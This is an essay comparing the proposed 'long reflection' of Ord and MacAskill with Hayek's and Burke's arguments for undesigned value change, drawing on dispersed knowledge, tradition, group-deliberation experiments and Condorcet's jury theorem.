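# Spontaneous order, tradition and dispersed knowledge: the case for letting values change without design

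## Convened reflection, undesigned change and the argument between them

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would put off irreversible choices while it works out what is of value. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill made the idea known from 2018 onwards, mostly among people who worry about human extinction and the very distant future. It conflicts with an older view, held in different forms by Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and critic of the French Revolution, and by the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek and philosopher Michael Oakeshott. They thought that inherited customs and moral habits contain more knowledge than any group of reasoners could assemble. If they were right, a body that met to decide what humanity should value would use only a small part of what humanity knows. Humanity might do better to let values keep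 changing as they mostly have, with nobody in charge.

### The long reflection

Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), is the second phase of a three-phase plan: reach existential security, reflect, then achieve humanity's potential. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy that potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia, and puts the risk for this century at about one in six. Existential security is the condition in which the risk is low and stays low. The forum post *What is existential security* gives Ord's arithmetic. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If it fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, 0.9, 0.81 and so on), the chance of surviving every century to come would be a little over 90 per cent. So the risk has to keep falling, and Ord expects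 that to require major changes to norms and institutions, which would come before the reflection starts.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) pressed Ord on what the reflection would look like in practice and whether it would just be politics. Ord answered that the three phases describe what humanity would do if it could act as a single agent. It would put out the fires, install alarms and sprinklers, and only then decide what to do with its resources. He agreed that public debate today falls far short of the consensus he has in mind, one that people would still accept in a thousand years. If disagreement about values cannot be resolved, he would settle for the best achievable compromise.

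Nobody has fixed the length of the long reflection. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it could be as long as it needs to be. *Long reflection*, a reference article on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists proposals of centuries (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in a 2019 research agenda for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute) and perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in 2018). Greaves and colleagues left open whether such a period would be warranted at all.

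MacAskill's case for the long reflection, in early statements collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), starts from past moral error. He says people have held abominable beliefs with great confidence. Even Aristotle, who gave much of his life to ethics, thought slavery was justified because some people could not otherwise have good things in life. MacAskill thinks people alive now probably make equally serious mistakes, so he imagines ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is of value. Compared with a future of billions of years, that is like thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. He thinks an AI system told to work out what is right and then do it would close off options, whereas AI systems that supplied arguments and left the judgement to people, at least at first, would keep them open.

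By the time of his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's picture of reflection was less like a formal discussion. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, quotes passages in which MacAskill wants many cultures to coexist, wants cultural evolution to guide the world towards better moral views, and treats migration as evidence about which societies are better to live in. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he also allows for a future in which people never converge on one vision and trade their way to a compromise. But a hostile review from AIER, a free-market research institute in the United States, quotes him rejecting an entirely laissez-faire approach because the forces of cultural evolution would then dictate how the future goes. Both sides give undirected change some role, and much of their disagreement is over whether anyone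 should steer it.

### Change that nobody directs

Undesigned value change is a change in what people value and which norms they follow that results from many separate actions and that nobody directs. Convened reflection is deliberation about values by a body set up for that purpose. A citizens' assembly on assisted dying is a small example, and the long reflection would be the largest. The two can overlap, since a thousand committees, each deliberating carefully, can together produce a change that none of them intended.

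Undesigned change can be quick. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that environmentalism and animal welfare went from the margins to the centre of common morality in the twentieth century. Within ten years of the environmental movement's start, he said, nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister. Campaigners pushed hard for these changes, but none of them directed the whole process. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, replied that factory farming and climate change had meanwhile got worse.

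Undesigned change is change that nobody directs, but people who admire it often credit it with more. A change can be undirected without producing an order that works (one in which people can predict each other, cooperate and settle disputes), and it can produce such an order without leaving people with better values. A fad is undirected and produces no such order. Slavery in Aristotle's Greece rested far more on custom than on anyone's plan, and the cities that practised it functioned for centuries, but that does not justify it. Ord makes the related point in *The Precipice* that the truth of an idea is only one of the things that help it spread and stick. Larks, who has more faith in competition than Ord does, agrees that some ideas spread because they are fun to believe or because they stigmatise anyone who doubts them.

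The AIER review shows how easily separate steps of the argument can be confused. It says humanity has groped its way through many scrapes and more people now live better and happier lives than ever, and it suggests leaving well enough alone. Longer and richer lives are decent evidence that undirected societies can produce a working order, but weaker evidence that people's values have improved. They also do not show how much of the gain came from parliaments, courts and reform movements that set out to change something.

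### Objections about feasibility and power

The best-known attack on the long reflection came from the economist Robin Hanson in October 2021. He argued that people's many small local choices, and the expectations and desires behind them, are correlated across people and over time. Within a few decades, these choices add up to broad, deep changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse, even where reversal is possible in principle. Building cities around the car would be an example. Such irreversible change is common, so to prevent it for centuries, humanity would have to control not only nuclear weapons, asteroids and pandemics but also the drift of daily life everywhere. Hanson thought coordination on that scale deserved to be called world government, whereas Ord had hoped to reach existential security with a bare minimum of binding international constraints.

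Hanson then argued that people living under such a regime would get used to a static world of value discussion, and that many would come to think it proper, even ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent that, and the regime might never end. The result would be value lock-in, a state in which present values become fixed or very hard to change, which the long reflection is meant to prevent. Hanson allowed that humanity might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

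Much depends on what counts as irreversible. A defender can say that the reflection only requires a ban on actions nobody could ever undo, such as launching self-replicating probes that soon travel too far to catch, and that cities, technologies and customs can be left alone. Hanson answered a similar suggestion by saying that reversibility depends on resources and coordination, and that with enough of both, it is unclear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. That seems too hasty about the probes, because physics limits whether anyone could catch them. His case is better for values, since a population that has come to love its new way of life will not devote resources to going back, whether or not it could.

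Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) had already attacked the order of the phases. He argues that removing the risk of nuclear war would probably require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on the weapons, which is the sort of decision the reflection is supposed to examine first. The same goes for enhancing human intelligence, which MacAskill thinks might happen before the reflection. Stocker also sees a risk of defection. If the first group to settle the galaxy stands to gain hugely, it may be rational for that group to break the pause. Everyone can see this and so expects the pause to fail, which makes waiting even less attractive. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold people to the pause, and they would have to do so for some five hundred generations who would make the sacrifice and never see the result.

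The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, complains that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to act as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. He also points out that historians call China's Hundred Schools of Thought, MacAskill's favourite example of a time when values were open, the Warring States period as well. No empire ruled China then, which may partly explain why so many philosophies flourished. On this view, anyone who fears lock-in should think first about the institutions that prevent empire, and Schliesser finds MacAskill uninterested in them.

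Defenders reply that carrying on as before is not an option. Ord thinks humanity cannot survive many more centuries at the present level of risk. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay defending the idea, adds that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago they might have taken slavery with them, and that unplanned settlement could lose most of what is valuable to a ruthless competition for resources. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that drift is safe. But most of it supports the first phase of Ord's plan, removing the dangers, and by definition those dangers have mostly gone by the time a reflection could begin. The rest supports restraint about settling space, which is much narrower than a pause in history.

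The same essay reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and it agrees that a thousand-year freeze is untenable. Its own version relies on AI, which might eventually do more reflection in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand.

### The argument from knowledge

Suppose every country agreed freely, the ban covered only the settlement of space, and AI helped complete the whole process in five years. Most of Hanson's objection would no longer apply, nor would Stocker's worries about five hundred generations of sacrifice. Someone persuaded by Hayek or Oakeshott would be just as doubtful, because they question what the participants could know, even if everyone was willing and the process was gentle.

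Some critics come close to this doubt. Stocker does not believe that philosophers work better in a vacuum. Thucydides could write his "possession for all time" only because he lived through a particular war in a particular place. Stocker also suspects, following Isaiah Berlin, that good ways of life conflict and that there is no single answer to find. That would limit what a reflection could deliver, but the limit would apply even to a body that knew everything. Larks comes closer. He argues that groups that misunderstood the world used to suffer for it through war, commerce and scarcity, so a society that suspends growth and competition in order to think may end up thinking worse, with nothing to weed out ideas that are merely catchy. He notes that Japan shut out the world for two centuries and made no great advance that he knows of, but one country is weak evidence. His worry is also about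 what corrects bad reasoning, whereas the older argument is about the material people have to reason with.

Set out in steps, that argument runs as follows. "Selection" here means only that some norms spread and others die out.

1. People hold much of what matters for living together only in dispersed form (in fragments, spread over many minds) or in tacit form (they show it in what they do and cannot fully put it into words).
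2. Norms that have evolved carry this knowledge.
3. No convened body could gather it or reconstruct it.
4. What selection kept is on the whole worth having.
5. The conditions that made selection work still hold.

So people should leave values to change undesigned.

Suppose a farming village has a rule that no family may sell its land to outsiders, and nobody can say why, except that it has always been so. A commission asks for reasons, hears only weak ones and recommends abolishing the rule. The rule is abolished, and in the next bad harvest half the villagers sell their land and cannot buy it back. The rule reflected knowledge about bad years that no villager could have stated and the commission had no way to collect, as the first three premises predict. But the rule might instead have lasted because it suited the three families who owned most of the land, in which case the fourth premise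 fails. Or it might have served the village well until people took jobs in town, in which case the fifth fails.

Hayek explains dispersed knowledge and much of how selection works. Oakeshott's view that some know-how exists only in use is the strongest reason to think that a body of reasoners could not reconstruct what a practice contains. Burke adds the presumption in favour of whatever has lasted. The fifth premise often goes unstated. Evidence can test several of these claims better than philosophy can. Anthropologists can check whether customs hold knowledge that their followers cannot explain, and the history of cruel or wasteful customs that lasted for centuries bears directly on whether survival is a sign of worth. MacAskill meant his remark about Aristotle and slavery as a reason to reflect, but it also counts against the fourth premise.

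The first three premises, if true, show that a convened body would do the job badly, but not that the undesigned process does it well. Someone who accepts them but rejects either of the last two will conclude that both approaches are unsound. Hanson has since moved close to that position. He still thinks the long reflection is a bad idea, but in his later theory of cultural drift he argues that selection no longer keeps modern norms adaptive.

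## Hayek: dispersed knowledge and rules that nobody designed

Hayek developed his argument about knowledge in a dispute over economic planning and later extended it to morals. Some economists of the time thought a central board could run an economy as well as markets could. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek replied that they had mistaken the problem. If a single mind knew every resource, every technique and everything people wanted, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But these facts are scattered among millions of people as incomplete and often contradictory bits of knowledge, so the problem is how to use them when nobody knows them all.

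Hayek granted that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought it would lack knowledge of particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of temporary opportunities. Statistics cannot capture much of this knowledge, because their compilers have to group together things that differ in location and quality, and a good decision may depend on those differences.

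### The price of tin

In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because somewhere in the world a new use for it has turned up or a source of supply has failed. It doesn't matter which. The few buyers who know about the shortage look for tin elsewhere, and the price rises. The owner of a canning factory on another continent finds that tin costs more and switches some production to another material. That makes the other material scarcer, so its users economise too and turn to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful of them know why it became scarce.

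A factory owner already knows his own machines, stocks and customers. If he also knows a single number, the price, he can fit his plans to those of people he has never heard of. To get the same result, a planner would have to learn what every such owner knows before it went out of date. Hayek did not think the adjustments were ever perfect, but he found it remarkable that people moved in the right direction without orders.

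According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, buyers and sellers find out what they will pay or accept partly by making offers and seeing what happens. Until they do, there is no correct price, so a planner could not find it even with full access to what traders know and a powerful computer. Traders also find out quickly when they are wrong. A seller who charges too much loses customers and their own money.

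Near the end of the 1945 essay, Hayek remarked that the same problem arises with language and with most of our cultural inheritance. People constantly use rules and symbols they do not understand, and so draw on knowledge they do not have. He gave the idea a paragraph there and developed it fully about thirty years later.

### Orders that grow

*Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982), first published as three volumes between 1973 and 1979, begins by defining order as a condition in which someone who knows part of a thing can form expectations about the rest that have a good chance of proving right. Hayek used two Greek words to distinguish how order arises. A *taxis* is a made order, such as an army drawn up for battle. It serves the purpose of the person who arranged it and can be only as complex as that person can survey. A *cosmos* is a grown or spontaneous order that nobody arranged. It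 has no purpose of its own, though people may find it very useful, and it can be more complex than any mind could grasp.

Hayek compared the spontaneous order of a society to that of a crystal. A chemist grows a crystal by creating conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves, since nobody could put each atom in place. The chemist can predict the crystal's general form but has little control over its details. Similarly, Hayek thought that people who rely on spontaneous order can have a far more complex society than anyone could plan, but they give up control over each person's position in it.

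A spontaneous order depends on rules, but only some rules can produce one. If everyone tried to kill each person they met, or ran away on sight, their behaviour would be regular but there would be no society. People don't need to be able to state the rules they follow. Hayek doubted that anyone had ever put all the rules of fair play into words. In his account, people followed rules for a very long time before they could express them, and they began to spell them out mainly when a chief or a judge had to settle a dispute. These statements usually left out part of what people did in practice, and they made sense only alongside other, unstated rules.

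Hayek calls the opposite outlook constructivism, the belief that people should design their institutions and morals, or at least justify them, by explicit reasoning. The Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs* cites Voltaire's advice that anyone who wants good laws should burn the existing ones and make new ones. In Hayek's view, constructivists suffer from a "synoptic delusion", the idea that one mind could know all the relevant facts and build a good society from them.

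Hayek also argued against trying to justify each moral rule by its benefits. People need rules because they cannot foresee the results of most of their actions. If they could, they could judge each act by its results and do without rules. The benefit of any one rule also depends on which other rules people follow. A rule that borrowers must repay on time does little good where nobody respects property. So a committee that assessed the rules one by one would always have to take most of the others for granted. This is a serious difficulty for a long reflection meant to start from nothing, but a much smaller one for a body that examines a few rules at a time.

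Hayek also conceded that a spontaneous order need not rest on rules that arose spontaneously, a point that people who cite him on tradition tend to forget. He thought it at least conceivable that people could deliberately make every rule and the order would still be spontaneous, because its details would depend on facts the designers never knew. For example, a government can write the highway code without anyone planning who will be on which road at nine o'clock. Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, makes a related point against Hayek, that markets exist only with particular sets of rules. The tin example therefore assumes that rules of property and contract are already in place. It shows what people can achieve under good rules, but not whether good rules have to arise without design.

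### Tradition between instinct and reason

To show that they do, or at least that they mostly have, Hayek needed a theory of where rules come from. He gave one in "The Three Sources of Human Values", the epilogue to the third volume. It begins as a reply to a book that recognised only two kinds of value, those that are innate and those produced by rational thought. Hayek thought this left out the most important source, tradition, which is neither genetic nor the work of anyone's reasoning.

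Hayek pictured three layers of instincts and rules. The bottom layer is made up of instincts that suited bands of fifteen to forty hunters and gatherers. The middle layer is rules that people inherited from each later kind of society, and the thin top layer is rules that they adopted deliberately for known purposes. The layers conflict because, for example, instinct favours sharing with needy neighbours, whereas a market society depends on people holding goods back to sell to strangers whose needs they never see. Hayek thought civilisation grew largely because traditional rules restrained such instincts, and that people have resented that restraint ever since.

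Hayek argued that mind and culture developed together and that people became intelligent by learning rules. On this account, nobody can judge a tradition from outside all tradition, because even its critics rely on ways of thinking that they learned from one.

New rules begin when someone breaks an old one. Hayek's examples include bartering with outsiders, competing with fellow craftsmen and lending money at interest, all of which once violated custom. The rule-breakers sought their own advantage and did not know they were helping anyone else. If the practice also made their group more prosperous, the group grew and the practice spread with it. Society at large adopted the new rule "not by a formal vote, but by gradually spreading acceptance".

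Hayek gives different accounts of how the more successful groups win. He suggests that they grew more by attracting outsiders than by having more children, but a page later he says that they probably exterminated groups that failed to acquire the traits needed for larger societies. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that undesigned change improves values, because people exercise some judgement about which life is better when they join or copy another society, but not when they are killed. Hayek also admits that almost nothing is known about how rules developed in the earliest groups, and he calls his account a conjectural history, meaning a story of how things could have happened.

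It is easy to see how charging interest gets started, because the lender gains from breaking the old rule. The story also has to explain rules that people follow against their own interest, and here it has a gap. Hayek recognised that it may be in each person's interest to disregard a rule on which everyone's success depends. A group that would prosper if all its members kept such a rule may therefore never establish it. Something inside the group has to reward those who comply or punish those who do not.

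### From tin to promises

People are expected to keep promises to strangers, even ones they will never meet again. Long-distance trade relies on this norm, and it has little basis in the instincts of people living in small bands, so it is the kind of rule Hayek's theory ought to explain best.

When tin becomes scarcer, its price goes up. If a port begins trading with distant cities, keeping promises becomes more valuable there, and something would have to play the role that price plays for tin. Esteem is an obvious candidate. Hayek thought morals survive because people think better of those who observe them and keep the rest out of decent company. That may well close the gap in his account, since esteem can make a burdensome rule worth following. But people give esteem for following a rule whether or not it is useful, so the esteem could stay the same even if the rule became vital or pointless.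 A family that refuses to eat with members of a lower caste can earn its neighbours' respect just as an honest merchant does.

Esteem can also lead people to hide what they know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) describes an experiment in which participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Urn A held two white balls and one dark one, and urn B held two dark and one white. Each person drew one ball in private and then announced a guess to the group. In a version by Angela Hung and Charles Plott, a correct guess earned 25 cents and a guess that matched the majority earned 75 cents, with equal penalties for failing. Cascades, in which people follow earlier guesses whatever they have drawn, appeared in 96.7 per cent of rounds. In one round, seven of the ten participants drew a ball that pointed to the right urn, but all ten named the wrong one.

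Sunstein uses such results mainly to explain why committees go wrong. But nobody in the experiment deliberates. People watch what others do, they gain by fitting in, and their own evidence never reaches anyone else. That is a fair description of how many customs persist. The payments were artificial, and people who break real norms sometimes win a following, but the experiment still counts against undesigned change at least as much as against convened reflection.

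Money is a better candidate. A merchant known for keeping promises gets more business, so the market supplies a fairly fast signal for this particular norm. This supports Hayek's case for commercial morals, which were his main concern, but not for norms about how to treat animals, dying people or anyone else who has nothing to pay with.

The remaining signal, which is central to Hayek's theory, is the rise and decline of whole groups. The port prospers, and other towns copy it or lose people to it. The price of tin gives a factory owner a number for one metal, but people in a town that envies the port see its wealth together with its harbour, religion, marriage customs and luck, and cannot easily tell which of these made it rich. The port's own citizens may never find out that promise-keeping helped. Hayek accepted this, and thought that neither the people who first practised a rule nor those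 who imitated them needed to know why it worked.

Errors in norms also take much longer to show than errors in markets. A factory owner who ignores the price of tin soon loses money, and other factories carry on. A town with a harmful norm can last for centuries, especially if its neighbours' norms are just as bad. When it does fail, honest and dishonest citizens both suffer, and most of them had no part in starting the norm.

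In *Neither Hayek nor Habermas* (2008), Sunstein makes a similar objection, arguing that blogs cannot gather dispersed knowledge as markets do because they have no equivalent of the price system. Much of the public argument through which values change today seems to lack one as well.

Hayek has a good reply, though it changes the argument. He compared moral rules to knives and hammers, which have their shape because it has proved useful in a great many situations. When two strangers make a bargain, one of them usually has to perform first and trust the other. That has been true for thousands of years, so a rule that deals with it doesn't need to change from week to week. On this view norms store old knowledge, while prices pass on new knowledge. That may well be true of norms, but then the case for them rests on the history of selection, and the tin example, though persuasive, doesn't support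 it. Anyone making that case has to show that selection really put the knowledge there, and that people still have the problem the rule once solved.

### Knowing the facts and knowing what is worth wanting

Most of the knowledge in the 1945 essay concerns circumstances, such as who has tin to spare or which ships have room, whereas a long reflection would be about ends. Hayek does mention ends when he says that only the individuals concerned know the relative importance of their ends. A planning board would struggle to find out how much each family wants canned food, so in this sense knowledge of ends is as dispersed as knowledge of tin. But this is knowledge of what people want, and Ord and MacAskill are asking whether people are right to want it.

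Prices do not help with that. Tin costs the same whether the buyer means to preserve food or to make weapons. Slaves in Aristotle's Greece also had prices, which presumably reflected conditions in mines and harvests, as the price of tin does. What the slaves knew about slavery had almost no effect on those prices, because only people with money to spend can move a price. This was exactly the kind of dispersed knowledge Hayek cared about, held by the people on the spot, and for centuries the undesigned process took no account of it. A commission that asked the slaves would have learned something that was not reflected in either custom or the market.

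Hayek explicitly extended the argument from means to ends in "The Case for Freedom" (1960, reprinted in *The Essential F.A. Hayek*, 2016). He argues that in a free society new aims occur to a few people first, that some of these aims later become those of most people, and that nobody can know what another generation will find good or beautiful. He adds that discussion is only the last stage in the discovery of new truths. New ideas come largely from people doing things in new ways, and they would stop coming if people were free only to think and talk.

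This seems mostly right, and it raises a problem for the long reflection. People often learn whether a way of life is good by living it or watching others live it. If people put off new ways of living while they debated for thousands of years, they might run short of new things to debate. MacAskill's later picture largely avoids this problem because it has many coexisting cultures.

Hayek goes further and says that the decline of the groups that held the "wrong" beliefs will ultimately decide what is good or bad. Yet a few lines earlier he warns that nobody can work out what our values ought to be merely from the fact that they evolved. That warning is sound, and it undercuts his conclusion, because a group's decline settles only which beliefs last. So his argument covers what people want and what they would discover by trying things, which is part of the evidence that any reflection would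 need. It does not show that people who had the evidence would judge it badly.

### What a meeting can gather

Psychologists have tested how well small groups pool what their members know. In a study by Garold Stasser and William Titus that Sunstein describes, groups of four chose between three election candidates, of whom A was clearly the best. When every member had 66 per cent of the information about each candidate, 67 per cent of people favoured A before discussion and 85 per cent did afterwards. The experimenters then scattered the information in A's favour, so that the members had only 33 per cent of the information about each candidate in common. Fewer than a quarter of people then favoured A before discussion, and even fewer did afterwards. Together the members knew enough to choose correctly, but they spent their time discussing what they all knew already.

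Sunstein gives several reasons why groups neglect information that only some members have. A fact that everyone has is more likely to come up, and people seem more competent, to others and to themselves, when they repeat what is familiar. Low-status members are especially likely to drop a point nobody else has raised. In another study, the groups would have done just as well by averaging their members' separate judgements without discussion.

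This supports Hayek's premise that convened bodies are bad at gathering dispersed knowledge, but the support is limited. The groups were small, they did well when they shared most of the information, and an organiser could ask for private written answers before anyone spoke. But a real body would face a harder task than the laboratory groups did, because somebody in those groups could have read out each missing fact, whereas Hayek's inherited rules are supposed to contain knowledge that no participant could state.

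In *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets* (2006), Sunstein recommends prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and so have a reason to reveal what they know. This is close to giving a committee its own price system. But a bet needs an outcome to settle it, and no event will ever settle whether animals matter as much as people. People can still bet on whether a ban on factory farming would raise food prices, and a reflection could use the answer.

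### How much reform Hayek allows

*The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) collects the harsher criticisms of the theory, including one critic's complaint that it offers no better advice than "wait and see". That is a fair worry about the selection mechanism taken alone. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* argues that a society that assesses its rules by reasoning may avoid the harm of leaving that task to group selection. Hayek left more room for reform than his critics and some of his admirers suggest.

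Hayek called his method immanent criticism. The critic judges one rule of a tradition by its fit with the tradition's other rules, which the critic accepts for the time being. By fit he meant mainly whether people who follow the rules can go about their business without getting in each other's way. Suppose farmers customarily let water run off their land even when it damages a neighbour's, and one farmer, out of consideration, starts to prevent it. This breaks with common practice, but neighbours can now plan with fewer unpleasant surprises, and the new rule may spread because it fits the other rules better than the old one did. Hayek thought people should be prepared to question every rule in this way, though never all of them at once.

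How far such criticism can reach depends on what else the tradition contains. An opponent of slavery had a principle to appeal to in a society that already professed one law for all human beings, but a critic in Aristotle's Athens had much less. Hayek accepted the consequences. He gave the example of an old man whose Inuit band, following its customs and with his agreement, has left him behind to die at the start of the winter migration. Hayek thought it would be clearly wrong for a stranger to revive him, unless the stranger was able and willing to take him into a different society and provide for him there. Many readers will find this hard to accept. A body looking for moral truths binding on everyone, as MacAskill's might, would want to ask whether the custom itself was right, but on Hayek's terms nobody can ask that from outside every tradition.

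Hayek was more willing to intervene in law. English common law judges build up rules case by case, and he admired the result, but he called the process "a sort of one-way street". Once judges have gone a long way in one direction, they often cannot turn back, even when the results are plainly bad. They may also be too slow to deal with wholly new circumstances. And if a judge suddenly changes a settled rule, people who relied on it suffer. A legislature can announce a new rule in advance and apply it only to the future.

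Hayek's other reason for legislation was that existing law could be biased. The law between master and servant, and between landlord and tenant, had largely followed the views of one side, because nearly all judges had once come from the ranks of masters and landlords. The village rule against selling land to outsiders might have survived for a similar reason. Hayek allowed that lawmakers might have to revise whole sections of the law in such cases. So an undesigned rule can be unjust, people can recognise the injustice, and a convened body may be the right one to change the rule.

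The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule goes further in *Common Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason* (2007), arguing that constitutional precedent is no better a store of hidden wisdom than statutes are. In remarks published by Harvard Law School, he notes that judges hear from two parties under strict procedures, whereas legislators talk to many people and have to face them at elections. If so, legislation sometimes draws on more dispersed knowledge than precedent does. A defender of Hayek could answer that precedents build up over thousands of disputes, each with its own facts, and no legislature hears them all. Which draws on more knowledge probably varies with the subject.

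Many kinds of organized reflection pass Hayek's tests. A law commission can review the rules on tenancy and recommend changes. A citizens' assembly on assisted dying can ask how a proposed rule fits with what people already accept about consent and the duties of doctors, and leave others to adopt or ignore its conclusions. Hayek himself drew up a model constitution. A worldwide debate lasting centuries would pass too, as long as people remained free to live by its provisional answers or by different ones.

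Hayek would reject a body that set out to rebuild morality from first principles or ranked everyone's ends in a single order, and above all one with the power to stop others from trying something else. In the 1960 text he does not object to organisation as such, and he counts organised groups among the competitors. He argues that the process stops being experimental when one agency gains an exclusive right to decide because people presume that it knows best. A long reflection that controlled how people lived would fail this test. A ban on settling space until humanity had thought about it would also fail, but only for that one activity.

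The ban is the harder case. Hayek remarks in passing that evolved rules often cope well with frequent, minor disturbances of social order but may not prevent the rare events that destroy it altogether. Selection works on events that recur. Nobody has inherited a custom about launching probes that can never be recalled, and a society that got this wrong might not get a second attempt.

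## Burke: inherited judgment and the pooling of many minds

Burke trusted inherited norms because many people had helped shape them and had lived by them. He thought no single generation could reason its way to anything as reliable. Hayek, writing almost two centuries later, expected good rules to spread because the groups that followed them did well. Burke said little about competition between groups.

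In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790, in *Select Works of Edmund Burke*), a long letter to a Frenchman, Burke attacked the French National Assembly and Richard Price, a dissenting minister in London who had preached a sermon praising the Revolution. Price claimed that the English had won the right to choose their governors, dismiss them for misconduct and frame a government for themselves. Burke answered that they had inherited their liberties and should repair that inheritance without knocking it down. He accepted some change, because he thought a state with no means of changing could not preserve itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* distinguishes conservatives of his kind, who expect traditions to keep changing gradually, from reactionaries.

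### Burke's reasons for deferring to the past

In his best-known argument, Burke compares reason to money. He suspected that each person's private stock of reason was small, and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". By prejudice he meant a judgment that people have already formed before a situation arises, whether or not they can defend it. When English thinkers came across a widespread prejudice, he said, they looked for the wisdom hidden in it and seldom failed to find it. Burke should have been warier of this success. A clever person can find wisdom in almost any custom, including a bad one, so a search that nearly always succeeds is poor evidence that the wisdom is there.

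Burke also valued prejudice because it is ready for use. Someone who has to work out from scratch whether to return a lost purse may hesitate, or may reason their way to keeping it, while someone brought up to return it does so. Prejudice supplies a motive and a habit along with the belief. It therefore makes people more likely to act on what they believe, but this applies equally to false beliefs, since a person raised to despise foreigners doesn't hesitate either. This raises a practical problem for the long reflection, because even if the participants reached the right conclusions, those conclusions might guide nobody's behaviour until parents had taught them to children for a few generations.

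Burke also argued that the effects of reform often show only late. A measure that does harm at first may turn out well, and attractive schemes that begin pleasingly often end badly. He concluded that government needs more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime. One of his targets was the Assembly's new map of France, which he described as 83 square departments, each eighteen leagues by eighteen. The old boundaries had grown up by accident and were sometimes inconvenient, but people had learned to work around them. He expected the new ones to cause trouble that nobody had yet learned to deal with, though he admitted that he did not know the country well enough to say what the trouble would be. The departments have now lasted more than two hundred years, so a French follower of Burke would presumably defend them.

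Prescription is a legal doctrine under which long possession gives a good title, even if the first holder had none. Burke used it against the Assembly's seizure of church lands, and extended it to whole governments. Long usage, he wrote, "mellows into legality governments that were violent in their commencement". Prescription therefore protects people who have arranged their lives around an institution, without showing that the institution is wise or began justly. The law had encouraged monks to enter monasteries and honoured them for it, so Burke thought it tyrannical for a legislature to then turn them out and disgrace them.

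Burke agreed that society is a contract, but he thought its aims take many generations to achieve, so it joins the living with the dead and the unborn. The living can't dissolve it when it suits them, as partners in a pepper and coffee business can. He called the people alive at any time society's "temporary possessors and life-renters". They may use the estate, but they have no right to ruin it or to break the entail, the legal arrangement that kept a family's land together for its heirs.

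### Knowledge and obligation

Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, separates Burke's claim that institutions contain latent wisdom from his claim about the partnership between generations. Burke's arguments that each person's private stock of reason is small and that the effects of reform appear late belong with the claim about wisdom. They concern what people can know, so evidence could count against them, and people who knew more would have less need to defer to institutions. Prescription, the principle that long use establishes a right, concerns what people owe one another, as does the partnership between generations. Both would still apply if the living knew everything.

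Burke's arguments from obligation give little support to undesigned change as such. A generation that acted on its own opinions and launched probes nobody could recall would be treating a rented estate as its own. The partnership with the unborn is therefore a fairly good argument for the restraint that Ord and MacAskill want. It might also count against letting a valuable norm fade through neglect.

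Burke wrote that the English had made no discoveries in morality and that he thought there were none to make. If he was right, a long reflection would discover nothing, and undesigned change could not improve anyone's values either. Few people would now accept his view. Most think that those who came to see slavery as wrong had learned something, which is why MacAskill's example of Aristotle is so persuasive.

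Burke's account of how to reform is more useful. In it, a good reformer moves slowly, watches the effect of each step and lets it guide the next. Burke said that people with much less understanding than the leader had improved every plan he had seen. He thought decisions affecting many generations should draw on "more minds than one age can furnish". A deliberation lasting centuries would meet that requirement better than a single assembly, provided people kept trying things in the meantime.

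### Counting independent judgments

Legal scholars have turned Burke's bank of ages into a "many-minds" argument that the pooled judgments of many people are more reliable than those of one person or a few. Ferejohn (2010) doubts that Burke's position is an obvious case of such an argument. Burke's appeals to obligation are not, but the passage about the bank comes close, and it has the advantage that its claim can be quantified.

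Vermeule does this with a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and each judge is more likely than not to choose the right one. Suppose also that the judges are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then more reliable than a single judge, and becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows.

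If three judges are each right 55 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 17 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41 per cent. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time. For 101 judges, the same method adds up every case in which 51 or more are right:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

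Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The total is about 84 per cent, and with 1,001 judges it would be about 99.9 per cent.

The judges could also be generations, each deciding whether a norm is worth keeping. At 25 years each, 101 generations go back roughly to classical Athens. If every generation thought the matter through for itself, a person today with a 55 per cent chance of being right would do well to defer to the majority of generations, even when convinced that it was wrong. Vermeule compares this to always accepting a mathematician's answers to a series of problems, including the ones that look mistaken.

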